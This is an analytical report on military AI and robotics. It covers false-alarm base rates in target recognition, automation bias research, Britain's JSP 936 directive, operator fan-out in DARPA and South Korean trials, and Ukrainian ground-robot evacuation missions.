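Target recognition software is trained on pictures that people have labelled. When it detects a new object, it scores how closely the object resembles a target such as a tank. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts the operator. A lower threshold catches more tanks but also produces more false alarms, so choosing one partly means deciding whether a missed tank or a false alarm is worse.

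The software can miss a vehicle under a net, mistake a rock or decoy for a vehicle, or mislabel a real one. Performance often drops when snow, dust or a different camera angle makes the images differ from those used in training. A label that was once correct can also be out of date. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an American strike on a school during the Iran war that allegedly relied on old data. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people checking it failed to catch the error. Better image recognition might not have helped, since the building could have been exactly where the data placed it.

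Even good software produces mostly false alerts when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. The software detects 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else.

True alerts: 90% of 10 = 9

False alerts: 5% of 990 = 49.5, or about 50

The operator gets about 59 alerts, of which only 9, or about 15%, are right. One real target also goes unnoticed.

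These figures are invented, but the problem is general. The 5% error rate produces many false alerts because it applies to 990 harmless objects, while the 90% detection rate applies to only 10 targets. The proportion of correct alerts therefore depends heavily on how common targets are where the army points the camera.

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
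|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | About 67% |
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | About 15% |
| 1 | About 1 | About 50 | About 2% |

The top row might describe an armoured column in open country. The bottom row is closer to a supply route, such as the one the Gereon guarded in Kenya, where nearly everything that passes is friendly or civilian. The same software could work well against the column and be nearly useless on the supply route. For half the alerts to be correct when there are 10 real targets, the maker would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9%.

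A single accuracy figure can hide these problems. The software in the example classifies about 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate. Software that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, even though it would miss every target. A buyer needs to know at least the share of real targets the software finds, the share of other objects it flags, and the conditions under which both were measured.

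Armies seldom publish accuracy figures for targeting software. In 2021, Defense One reported that an experimental US Air Force program had performed badly when the sensor and angle changed. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but was 90% confident in its answers. The operator would have seen that confidence but not the error rate.

Katrina Manson reported later figures for Maven in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024). Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, which fell below 30% in snow. The software has had time to improve since then, so these percentages may be a poor guide to the version in Morocco. They also exclude false alarms, so they can't be used to work out how many of Maven's alerts were right. The announcements about ASGARD mention better "targeting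 precision" but give no percentage.

### How much time is left to check

A person who examines each alert can remove most of the false ones, if there is time. One officer might have to examine all 59 alerts from the example.

| Time for all 59 alerts | Time for each alert |
|---|---|
| 2½ hours | About 2½ minutes |
| 15 minutes, ten times faster | About 15 seconds |
| 3 minutes | About 3 seconds |

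In two and a half minutes, an officer can replay the video, look at the map and ask where the nearest friendly patrol is, but in three seconds he can only look at the box on the screen. Ten officers sharing the work would have about 30 seconds for each alert, still not enough to send a drone back for a second look. Leonguerrero was describing a single decision, so the officer in Morocco may have had far more than three seconds. The table shows the effect of a headquarters applying the same pace to a whole batch of alerts.

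Supporters of the software can reply, sometimes correctly, that faster processing leaves more time for judgment. Suppose a two-hour cycle used to include 110 minutes of relaying coordinates, searching for reports and finding a free gun, then 10 minutes for the commander to consider the target. If software cuts the first part to 2 minutes, the commander can keep his 10 minutes and the whole cycle takes 12, a tenth of the original time. He could even spend 20 minutes on the target and still finish more than an hour and a half sooner than before.

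A tenfold speed-up, such as the one ARX claims, need not leave people less time for judgment if the software saves that time on clerical work. But a three-minute cycle cannot include ten minutes of thought, however fast the software is. The need for speed also depends on who sets the deadline. When enemy guns are shelling friendly troops, each minute of checking keeps those troops under fire longer, so faster clerical work helps them. A commander who has merely set a target for speed could relax it whenever a picture is unclear.

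The officer also needs a way to get new evidence in the extra minutes, such as a second sensor or a call to a nearby unit. Looking longer at the same blurred picture may only make him more confident in his first impression. He must be free to hold fire without having to explain the delay.

Most of all, the number of decisions must not grow as fast as the software saves time. General Walker joked that he did not know what the corps staff would do with the 71 hours they had saved, but he also expected the corps to strike ten times as many targets a day, limited only by ammunition. The same number of officers would then have a tenth of the time for each target. Manson's report on Maven gives a smaller example from practice. A targeting officer said he could approve 80 targets an hour with the software and 30 without it. He used the time Maven saved to approve more targets, and his average time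 for each fell from two minutes to 45 seconds.

Critics quoted by Computer Weekly warn that speeding up targeting decisions with AI will inevitably lead to more civilian casualties. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since an army could keep the number of targets steady and use the time saved for checking. But ASGARD and Maven are promoted as ways to do more and do it faster, so the critics have reason to worry.

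### Whether people catch the mistakes

Time to check helps only if people are willing to disagree with the software. Researchers have tested this in experiments, mostly with civilians.

The broadest study is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Britain, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

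People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust the system's advice slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how the adviser was described. This suggests that a short introductory course could make soldiers trust the software more without teaching them when it fails. However, the experiment did not test such a course, and people with different knowledge of AI may differ in other ways too.

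*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments on simulated drone strikes with more than 500 participants in total. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to strike. After their first answer, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, doing so about two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time.

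The task was deliberately hard, and deferring to advice is reasonable when your own memory is poor. Participants could not have known that the robot's advice was random. A trained officer with a map, a radio and a legal adviser should do better than a volunteer who has seen an image for less than a second. But unlike the volunteers, the officer may be tired and have comrades under fire.

Automation bias would matter a great deal in the example with 59 alerts, even with the same software and a human in the loop. An officer who approves all 9 real targets and rejects 90% of the 50 false alerts approves 14 targets, 5 of them wrong. If he defers to the software and rejects only half the false alerts, he approves 34 targets, 25 of them wrong.

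Exercises such as Haraka Storm and African Lion would be good places to test how well officers catch false alerts. The organisers could mix known false alerts in with the real ones and count how many the officers approved, then repeat the test at different speeds and after the officers had slept badly. This would cost little compared with the exercise itself, and it would show commanders whether the person at the end of the cycle is catching the system's mistakes.

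### What Britain's rules require

Britain's main rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It expressly covers software that detects, recognises and identifies objects for reconnaissance, and software that helps staff plan or allocate tasks. ASGARD does this kind of work, and the ministry awarded the first ASGARD contracts in January 2025, so the directive presumably applies to it in full.

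JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. Its five ethical principles are all compulsory.

| Principle | What the ministry must do |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Assess the good and bad effects on people throughout the system's life |
| Responsibility | Establish who answers for the system and how people control it |
| Understanding | Make sure the relevant people understand the system and its outputs |
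| Bias and harm mitigation | Act in advance to reduce unintended bias and harm |
| Reliability | Show that the system is reliable, robust and secure |

The principle of responsibility addresses human control, which India's five published principles don't mention. The British directive also bases its policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement that suits the context. It does not require a person to approve every attack. It also doesn't list forbidden systems, because the ministry judges a system by how it works more than by what it does. In principle, a version of ASGARD that attacked without individual approval could comply if the ministry were satisfied that people still controlled it in some other way.

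Project teams must take legal advice at the start. If they buy a civilian robot with AI, they must identify how military use differs from the conditions its makers designed it for and test how far its performance drops. When a team cannot meet a requirement, it may adapt the rules to its project, but it must assess and manage the extra risk.

The provision most relevant to automation bias recommends, but does not require, that when AI advises an operator, the team identify other sources of the same information and where they come from. This would show how much the operator depends on the AI. For ASGARD, it might mean that an officer who receives a target from a Gereon also knows whether a drone or a patrol has seen it. If nothing else has, the officer would know that he is relying on one robot. A team in a hurry could skip this step and still comply.

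JSP 936 requires confidence in a system to match the reliance that people place on it, and whoever owns the risk must judge whether the evidence is good enough. It sets no maximum rate of false alerts or any other measure of reliability. This is reasonable for a directive that covers both personnel software and targeting, since no single number could suit both. But the decision rests with officials whose evidence the public may never see. The ministry's guidance on assessing ethical risk, the second part of the directive, was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for a research tool that the ministry's scientists helped to create.

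The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist, and tells teams that fall short to plan how they will comply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing the directive. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to go further by making testing mandatory and being more open about how the armed forces use AI.

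General Walker says ASGARD changes every eight to twelve weeks, which will make it difficult to keep testing up to date. Frequent updates can fix faults quickly, but an error rate measured in spring may not describe the software soldiers use in autumn. 4 Brigade is due to go to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027, about five months after ARX announced the link with its robots. At ASGARD's rate of change, the soldiers will probably deploy with software at least one version newer than the one they tried in Kenya.

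## DARPA and South Korean trials: one person directing several machines

At Fort Polk, each of the 35 drones in one company's attack had its own operator. Armies want one soldier to direct several machines, which would free the others for different work. In October 2026, the South Korean army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held relevant trials a day apart. The American vehicles drove and searched with very little help, while the South Korean generals were frank about how many people their machines still need.

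### Four vehicles on a hill in Kentucky

DARPA's RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) develops software that drives vehicles across rough terrain at least as fast as a person would. The vehicles build maps from their sensors as they drive, so they can operate without GPS, according to Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*.

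The driving software had been tested for years. DARPA (2023) reported that in March 2023 teams ran 12 vehicles at Fort Irwin for a total of 246 miles in 24.6 hours, averaging 10 miles an hour over ground with rocks and ditches that could disable a vehicle. In November 2025, the regiment that plays the enemy there used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. By January 2026, DARPA described the programme as close to its end in *RACER’s finish line* (2026).

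The October 15 demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, added a search for targets. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command had asked whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find the enemy. Four vehicles took part, three of them carrying drones. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which retells a US Army article, gives the fullest account of the sequence of events.

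| Step | Vehicles | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Waited | Received a simulated tip from satellite images and gave the vehicles a mission |
| Route | Waited | Marked a grid over ground the vehicles could cross |
| Search | One drove up a hill while three stayed behind | Monitored movements and communications from a room |
| Detection | The lead vehicle stopped halfway up and waited for orders | Received a cropped image of the possible target |
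| Support | Two more moved up to cover the first | Monitored |
| Attack | Held fire until a person approved | Approved a simulated rocket strike on a target about 300 yards away |
| Assessment | The last vehicle came forward as the leader reached the top | Monitored |

In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said that all the movement and detection was autonomous, "but they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger." This was human-in-the-loop control. Having the lead vehicle stop and wait is a sensible default, but on a real hillside an enemy could shoot at it while it stood still.

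The small cropped image is quick to check and easy to send over a weak link, but it leaves out whatever surrounds the object. A crop of a truck may exclude the farmhouse behind it or a friendly squad twenty metres to its left, and an operator needs to know about both before firing. Gregory said the operator had full control over how to respond to what the robots saw. It is unclear whether the operator could also ask for the whole frame, or send up a drone for a second view, before approving the shot.

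It is also unclear how many people ran the vehicles. A photograph of the demonstration shows "an operator" supervising all four, but OKDIARIO describes operators, in the plural, watching from the room. If one followed the driving while another examined the images, the ratio was closer to two vehicles per person. Accounts also differ on smaller points. Digi24 writes that the suspicious object was a closed box with a drone inside, but OKDIARIO says the lead vehicle was carrying that box, which fits the rest of the story better.

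OKDIARIO notes that there are no published figures for hits, misses or response times. A single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95%, by the same calculation used for the supply robot's 13 runs at Fort Irwin. About two dozen invited visitors watched, so the organisers probably expected the demonstration to succeed. DARPA planned another trial for December 2026 to hear what soldiers think of the vehicles. That should be more informative, particularly if the soldiers have not helped to develop them.

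The Army had already tested this division of labour in the Arizona desert in 2020. Two robots drove across country, took turns covering each other and identified enemy forces, while a person decided whether to shoot, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Robots Hunt Tanks In Project Convergence* (2020). Six years later, the RACER team used four vehicles and for the first time connected the whole sequence, from a satellite image to vehicles on the ground, with a person still deciding whether to shoot.

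### Nineteen drones at Yangpyeong

On October 14, the South Korean army held an exercise called Army TIGER+ at a training ground in Yangpyeong, in the province around Seoul. The army flew 19 reconnaissance drones of nine types, including some that detect radio signals and some with cameras that record several bands of light, according to The Korea Times' *Recon, suicide drones spot targets, strike in Army's future warfare drill*. One small drone carried a rifle, so it could find a target and shoot at it.

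The drones sent live video to a command post. After one found a simulated enemy position, software recommended a weapon, officers reviewed the recommendation, and the battalion commander made the final decision. A 120 mm mortar then fired. Three one-way attack drones carrying grenades attacked a group of imaginary troops.

The software recommended a weapon only after a person or a machine had identified the position as hostile. That makes it less risky than software that picks out targets, since a poor recommendation would more often waste ammunition than hit the wrong people. The choice of weapon still partly determines who else gets hurt, because a mortar shell spreads fragments over a much wider area than a small drone's grenade does. An officer reviewing the recommendation would need to know whether the software had taken nearby civilians or friendly troops into account, or only the range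 and type of target.

Robots then went into a minefield ahead of the soldiers. Uncrewed reconnaissance vehicles, drones and engineering machines checked the ground and looked for enemy positions, while attack drones struck simulated trenches behind a smokescreen. Combat engineers cleared a passage, and an uncrewed lead team went through it before the tanks. Soldiers got out of their vehicles to take the last position on foot. Once they held it, transport drones brought ammunition and first-aid kits, and ground robots followed with more supplies.

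The army also used a jammer, an armoured vehicle's gun and a laser against drones, and the laser set one on fire. A separate command post first had to distinguish friendly drones from incoming ones. This is hard with 19 reconnaissance drones in use, besides those carrying grenades and supplies, and it gets harder if operators give each friendly drone less attention. An operator flying one drone knows roughly where it is, but someone supervising ten may not notice that one has drifted into the area where the laser is firing.

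Like the American breach at Fort Polk, this was a rehearsed demonstration against targets that did not fight back. One group of drones flew from a single ground station, but each drone or robot generally needed its own operator. "If you want to operate 10 drones, you need 10 people," said Major General Lee Kyung-jin, the army's policy chief. Machines now support soldiers, but Lee wants them to make up the core of a unit, with people commanding them.

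The army chief of staff, General Kim Kyu-ha, said this would take an integrated network as well as more drones. Brigadier General Nam Seung-hyun, who helps run the army's innovation work, said South Korea already had many of the individual technologies and that the difficulty was making them work as one system. If nine types of drone come with nine control screens, nobody can supervise them together, even if each one flies well.

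The army began testing a squad of soldiers and machines in July 2026. It plans to expand the trials to a company in 2027 and a battalion in 2028, then use the results to decide how to organise such units. If each machine still needs its own operator, each expansion will require as many extra operators as extra machines, so it would be cheaper to test whether one person can control several machines before the trials reach battalion size.

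### The fan-out formula

In research on how people work with robots, fan-out is the number of machines one person can direct. Crandall, Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably well without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again, for example by giving it a new route.

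Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot can drive safely for five minutes without attention, and its operator then needs one minute to check it and give it new instructions.

(5 ÷ 1) + 1 = 6

The operator spends a minute on each of six robots in turn, so each robot runs unattended for five minutes before he returns to it. In the formula, the division gives the number of robots that can run unattended while he works with another, and the "+ 1" is the robot he is working with.

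On rough ground the same robot might get stuck, or stop in confusion, after one minute.

(1 ÷ 1) + 1 = 2

Although the robot and the operator have not changed, four of the six machines now need someone else to direct them. A commander who organised his platoon around the first figure would be short of operators as soon as it left the track, and robots are supposed to be most useful off the track.

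The formula also explains General Lee's ten people for ten drones. An operator who cannot manage a second drone has a fan-out below two, because each drone needs attention again before he could finish dealing with another. For one person to direct ten, the neglect time would have to be nine times the interaction time. If each interaction took a minute, every drone would have to operate unattended for nine minutes, a long time for a small drone near an enemy.

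At Fort Knox, one person directing four vehicles would have needed a neglect time only three times as long as the interaction time. The tactics made this easier because three of the four vehicles were parked while the leader searched, and a parked vehicle can usually wait a long time for attention. Directing four vehicles that were each searching a different hill would be harder.

### Why six is an upper limit

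The schedule for six robots works only if they need help one at a time, but real machines get stuck at unpredictable times. If all six stop at once, perhaps because they have reached the same ditch, the last one waits five minutes before the operator looks at it.

Milder bunching also keeps robots waiting. Suppose the two times still average five minutes and one minute but vary at random, following the exponential distribution commonly used to model queues. A robot that needs help then waits an average of about 1.4 minutes before the operator gets to it. On average, only about four of the six robots are working, instead of five under the perfect schedule. Yet the operator has nothing to do for about a fifth of the time, so an officer watching him might conclude that he could take on a seventh robot.

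He also needs time to regain awareness when he turns from one robot to another, because he has to work out where the next one is, which way it is facing and what he last told it to do. Jorge Rivero's struggle to understand a single ravine from four cameras in Afghanistan suggests how long that can take. Adding even half a minute changes the answer considerably.

| | Five minutes of neglect | One minute of neglect |
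|---|---|---|
| Interaction takes 1 minute | 6 machines | 2 machines |
| Interaction takes 1½ minutes, including half a minute to regain awareness | 4 machines | 1 machine |

(The results in the bottom row are 4.3 and 1.7, rounded down because nobody can direct a third of a robot.)

Enemy fire reduces fan-out in two ways. A frightened or exhausted operator takes longer over each interaction, and a robot under fire cannot safely stand still for five minutes. The operator may also have to take cover, leaving every robot unattended at once. Heat and jamming can have the same effect. If one tablet controls six robots and shuts down in the desert heat, all six are cut off.

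The formula gives an average for robots that do similar work. A unit might reasonably use it to rule out an unworkable plan, but should not assign six robots to a soldier just because the formula allows six.

### What experiments have found

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) tested the effect of these delays using a simulation of one person supervising several independent drones. When they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator to reorient, finish with another drone, or notice that they needed attention, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by up to 67%.

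The largest delays came from operators not realising that a drone was waiting. Cummings and Mitchell also examined a highly automated system that went ahead unless the person objected, which is close to having a human on the loop. The number of drones one person could control still fell by 36%. Removing the approval step shortened the queue, but the person still had to notice when something was going wrong.

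A DARPA programme on swarms, large groups of robots that coordinate with one another, produced a more encouraging result. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of one commander directing a mixed swarm at an Army urban training site. The commander completed the missions with 100 robots, although his estimated workload frequently exceeded the overload threshold.

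The commander could direct one hundred robots, despite a limit of two or six, by giving tasks to groups and letting the software divide the work among the robots. Twenty robots surrounding a building on one instruction need about as much attention as one machine, at least while things go well. So fan-out limits the number of separate matters a person can follow more than it limits the number of vehicles. The result comes from one commander working with the team that had developed the system, so it would be rash to expect the same from a tired soldier with a week's training.

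Army units have managed far lower numbers with armed ground robots. Lacdan reported that the Army sometimes used two soldiers for one robot, a fan-out of one half. Those soldiers' robots were heavier, more dangerous and probably much less autonomous than the swarm commander's, but their experience is a better guide to what an ordinary unit can do.

Some Army researchers are now trying to shorten each interaction. The Army Research Laboratory is developing tools that show soldiers when a robot has departed from its plan and why, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025). These tools target the delay that Cummings and Mitchell found to be the largest. In August 2026 the laboratory also showed software that lets soldiers direct teams of drones and ground robots in ordinary language, ExecutiveGov reported. The software is meant to reduce workload,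 but the account includes no workload measurements. Speaking an order may be quicker than drawing a route on a tablet, but finding out that the robot has misunderstood "the second building on the left" could easily use up the time saved.

A more modest step is to give one person access to all the machines through a single screen, as a platoon leader had in an earlier Army experiment with a tablet linked to the unit's drones and other robotic systems, according to DVIDS. This would help with the South Korean army's integration problem and save a soldier from carrying several controllers. However, it does not lengthen neglect time, and a platoon leader would have to manage the machines while commanding the platoon.

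### Better driving, more decisions

RACER aims to lengthen neglect time by making vehicles drive better, and this seems to work for movement. An operator who marks a grid and lets the vehicles find their own way has far less to do than one who steers by camera. But a vehicle that searches for targets also interrupts its operator whenever it finds a possible one, and better driving does not prevent these interruptions.

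Suppose driving needs no attention from the operator. Each vehicle stops when it detects a possible target, as the leader did at Fort Knox, and waits for a person to check the image. If each vehicle finds something after every ten minutes of driving, on average, and a check takes two minutes, one person can direct six vehicles. If better software then lets the vehicles drive twice as fast over similar terrain, they find something every five minutes.

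| | Original speed | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between alerts | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time to check each alert | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Fan-out | 6 | 3.5 |
| Most alerts one person can check in an hour | 30 | 30 |

The faster vehicles reduce the number that one person can direct. They also don't let him search more ground in total, because he can still check only 30 alerts an hour, and the same amount of ground produces those 30 alerts. These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever alerts depend on the ground covered and a person must check each one. For this kind of mission, having vehicles drive themselves shifts the bottleneck from driving to identifying targets and approving attacks.

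Better target recognition could ease the new bottleneck. In places where most alerts are false, halving the false alerts could let the vehicles go almost twice as far between interruptions. The Army is working on this and has tested its recognition software for drones with an operational unit, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. It is pairing the software with a program that coordinates groups of drones, ahead of a live flight test in Arizona. The two need to be tested together, because an error rate that one operator can handle with one drone may overwhelm him with eight.

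The army could instead shorten the checks, which is tempting because it costs nothing and immediately improves the fan-out figure. Cutting each check from two minutes to 20 seconds would raise the number of slower vehicles per person from 6 to 31. But the operator would then have only 20 seconds to look at a cropped picture, with the next one already waiting, and automation bias is likely to be most harmful under those conditions.

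Separating the jobs would be less impressive but safer. One soldier could supervise the movement of four vehicles while another only examined possible targets, with authority to send a drone for a second look. This would take two people for four machines, half as many as the South Korean army would need today. The second soldier could also reject a target without worrying that a vehicle might crash in the meantime.

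Carrying supplies is different because nobody has to approve an attack. The operator has to deal with obstacles, lost links and people in the way, and better driving software reduces at least the problem of obstacles. Tom's Hardware reports that DARPA's account of Fort Knox lists carrying food, ammunition and other supplies among the jobs the same vehicles could do. One soldier directing several supply robots therefore seems a realistic goal for the next few years. If that succeeds, armies should be careful about assigning as many armed robots to each soldier, even when the vehicles and their driving software are identical.

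## Ukraine: ground robots and drones in combat

In October 2026, while DARPA and the South Korean army were holding their trials, Ukrainian soldiers logged 31,398 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots, about a thousand a day. No exercise can match that experience, particularly because the enemy was trying to destroy the robots. But most of the published evidence comes from units and officials who benefit when robots succeed, and the official count seems to exclude failed missions.

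### A thousand missions a day

The monthly total of missions has risen every month since January, when it was 7,511, according to Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives almost the same figures up to August. Its July total is five missions higher than the one the ministry released in November, which is weak evidence that someone rechecks the records.

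The numbers come from DELTA, the software Ukrainian units use to plan and report operations. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verify each robot mission, according to UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more*. The unit then earns points, which it can spend on drones and robots in Brave1's online market. Evacuating one wounded person earns 70 to 120 points, depending on difficulty, according to the ministry's *DELTA expands mission reporting and result tracking for ground robotic systems*.

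The points give units good reason to report every success and some reason to count a delivery twice. The checks should catch outright fabrication, but Brave1 also gives grants to robot makers, so it is not neutral. The ministry also has a stake in a rising total. In April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, set a goal of moving all front-line supply to robots, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026).

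Much of the growth came from more units taking part. Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) reports that their number rose from 117 to 230 in the first months of the year. That works out at about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit was no busier. Better reporting probably explains part of the earlier growth. Odessa Journal's *Ground robotic systems conduct 24,500 missions on frontline* (2026) gives more than 2,900 missions for November 2025, while Yehorov's *War robotics* gives nearly 2,000. In December, when units could first earn points for such missions, they had 4,300 supply missions verified in two weeks.

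The ministry does not divide its total by task, but *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) describes the "vast majority" as simple supply runs. At the start of the scheme, the ministry had verified 4,300 supply missions but only about 60 evacuations, which it had just begun to track. The Third Army Corps, which uses robots more than any other formation, reported about 20,000 runs and more than 600 wounded evacuated in a year, or roughly three people per hundred runs. Its commander, Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, published these figures himself, and Censor.NET relayed them in *Biletskyi*. They are at least consistent with one another, since the nearly 4,000 tonnes he reports works out to about 200 kg a run, a normal load for these machines.

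The best figure for mine work again comes from this corps, where robots and their operators do roughly 60% of the clearance, according to TechRadar's *Look, no humans involved!* (2026). Ukraine's National Guard reports placing 143,000 mines and other obstacles, but the figure in Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія за допомогою дронів і НРК доставила 6,2 тисячі тонн вантажів* (2026) combines aerial drones and ground robots.

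The monthly total excludes attacks by ground robots, which are probably a small share of all attacks by uncrewed machines. DELTA has records of more than three million strike missions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026), and aerial drones presumably flew nearly all of them.

### One man, seven attempts

DSnews.ua reported that General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then head of Ukraine's armed forces, made evacuation by robot a priority in July 2026. A rescue from the previous autumn shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of the method.

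A soldier with a shattered foot was stranded in a settlement under Russian control. Aerial drones brought him food and water, according to Soldier magazine's *Robot rescue*. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike* (2025) reports that by 33 days after his injury, Ukrainian units had lost six robots trying to reach him, including four borrowed from or sent by neighbouring units. The seventh was a Maul, a wheeled robot with an armoured capsule for one casualty, developed at the request of Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion.

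The Maul set out empty, steered remotely by its operator. A ground robot's low camera gives its operator a poor view, so crews like to have a reconnaissance drone overhead, as Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) explains. With 37 of its 64 km still to go, the Maul hit an anti-personnel mine, which damaged a wheel. If the routes out and back were equally long, it was about 5 km short of the wounded man, and the crew had to decide whether to put him in a damaged vehicle. They carried on, which seems right after six failures.

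A robot cannot lift a casualty, so he must climb in or have comrades load him. Nobody rides along to treat him, so he must get any treatment he needs for the next few hours before the lid closes. ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private “Spartak”* (2026) reports that before a different rescue, medics used a remote link to talk a wounded private's comrades through packing his wounds.

On the return leg, a Russian drone dropped a munition on the Maul, but the capsule protected the man inside, according to the President of Ukraine's office. The mission took 5 hours and 58 minutes. Driving 64 km at the reported average of 13 km/h would take just under five hours, so the robot probably stood still for about an hour. President Zelenskyy decorated at least seven people for the operation, which gives some idea of how many people it required.

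Jamming could have ended the mission at any point, although sources disagree about how vulnerable ground robots are. Kirichenko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that they are harder to jam than aerial drones, while the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal reports that hills and vegetation make them harder to control by radio. Both can be true, because a hill that blocks a jammer's signal may also block the operator's.

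### When the robot stops with someone inside

Early in 2026, a robot of Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade was carrying a wounded soldier along a 12 km evacuation route. About halfway, the crew were told to hide the robot because there were too many drones in the sky. Nets along the roadside made it difficult to turn into the forest, so they stopped it on the road. A Russian first-person-view (FPV) drone, which its pilot steers through an onboard camera, hit the robot. The crew had no contact with the robot for 10 to 15 minutes, the unit's commander says in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated* (2026). The soldier survived and reached safety.

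During those minutes the crew could not know whether the robot still worked or the man was alive. When a supply robot stops, the unit may lose a load of water, but here the same failure left a man who could not walk inside a robot that the enemy had already found.

Other published rescues had similar moments.

| Rescue | What went wrong | How the soldier got out |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-held settlement, autumn 2025 | Six robots lost; the seventh hit a mine, then a drone bombed it | The seventh robot drove him out |
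| Near Vovchansk, December 2025 | The robot fell into a snow-covered crater | A mortar crew nearby pushed it free |
| 53rd Brigade, January 2026 | Ten failed attempts and two lost robots | The 11th attempt succeeded |
| 25th Airborne Brigade, early 2026 | An FPV drone hit the robot while it stood on a road | He survived the hit and reached safety |
| 58 km route, 1st Separate Medical Battalion | An FPV drone hit the robot about 4 km after loading | Soldiers from a neighbouring unit took him out of it |

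Gwara Media reported the rescue near Vovchansk. *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt* (Levytska, 2026) describes the January rescue, and Militarnyi's *UGV MAUL with Armored Capsule Rescued Wounded Soldier* adds the number of robots lost. The last case comes from Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline*. The passenger told his battalion that he never heard the drone. United24 Media quotes him as saying, "I was just driving, and then there was an explosion." When he heard soldiers approaching, he shouted that he was alive.

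In two of the five rescues, people had to go to the robot, a trip the robot should have made unnecessary. The true record is probably worse, because these rescues ended well and a unit has little reason to publicize a failure, such as a man dying in a capsule while his comrades tried to restore the link.

Before loading anyone, a crew should know how long they will wait after losing contact, which unit is nearest to each part of the route, and whether that unit has agreed to go. With a radio in the capsule that works independently of the robot, they could find out whether the passenger was alive. If a robot carrying a casualty loses its link but can drive home without help, it would do better to keep going than to stop.

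Some robots may soon be able to drive themselves. A Ukrainian National Guard unit scanned a route with a laser, made a three-dimensional map, and had a robot drive almost 20 km along the route with nobody steering, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. The crew used the time to watch for mines and drones. This would be valuable in an evacuation, although the map will not show craters made after the scan.

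Evacuation by robot may still be reasonable despite these problems. Drones have made the area near the front so dangerous that ordinary vehicles can no longer collect the wounded there. Stretcher bearers would be as visible as the robot, but slower and without armour. Without the robot, the man with the shattered foot would probably have had to stay where he was.

### How many robots Ukraine loses

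The ministry's monthly announcements do not include a loss rate. It can't be calculated from DELTA's published totals either, because the system logs each *successful* mission, according to the Kyiv Independent. The table shows how many losses could be missing from these figures, based on October's 31,398 successes and the simplifying assumption that every failed trip destroys the robot.

| Chance of losing the robot on a trip | Average successful trips before a loss | Robots lost in October |
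|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | About 640 |
| 5% | 19 | About 1,650 |
| 10% | 9 | About 3,500 |
| 25% | 3 | About 10,500 |

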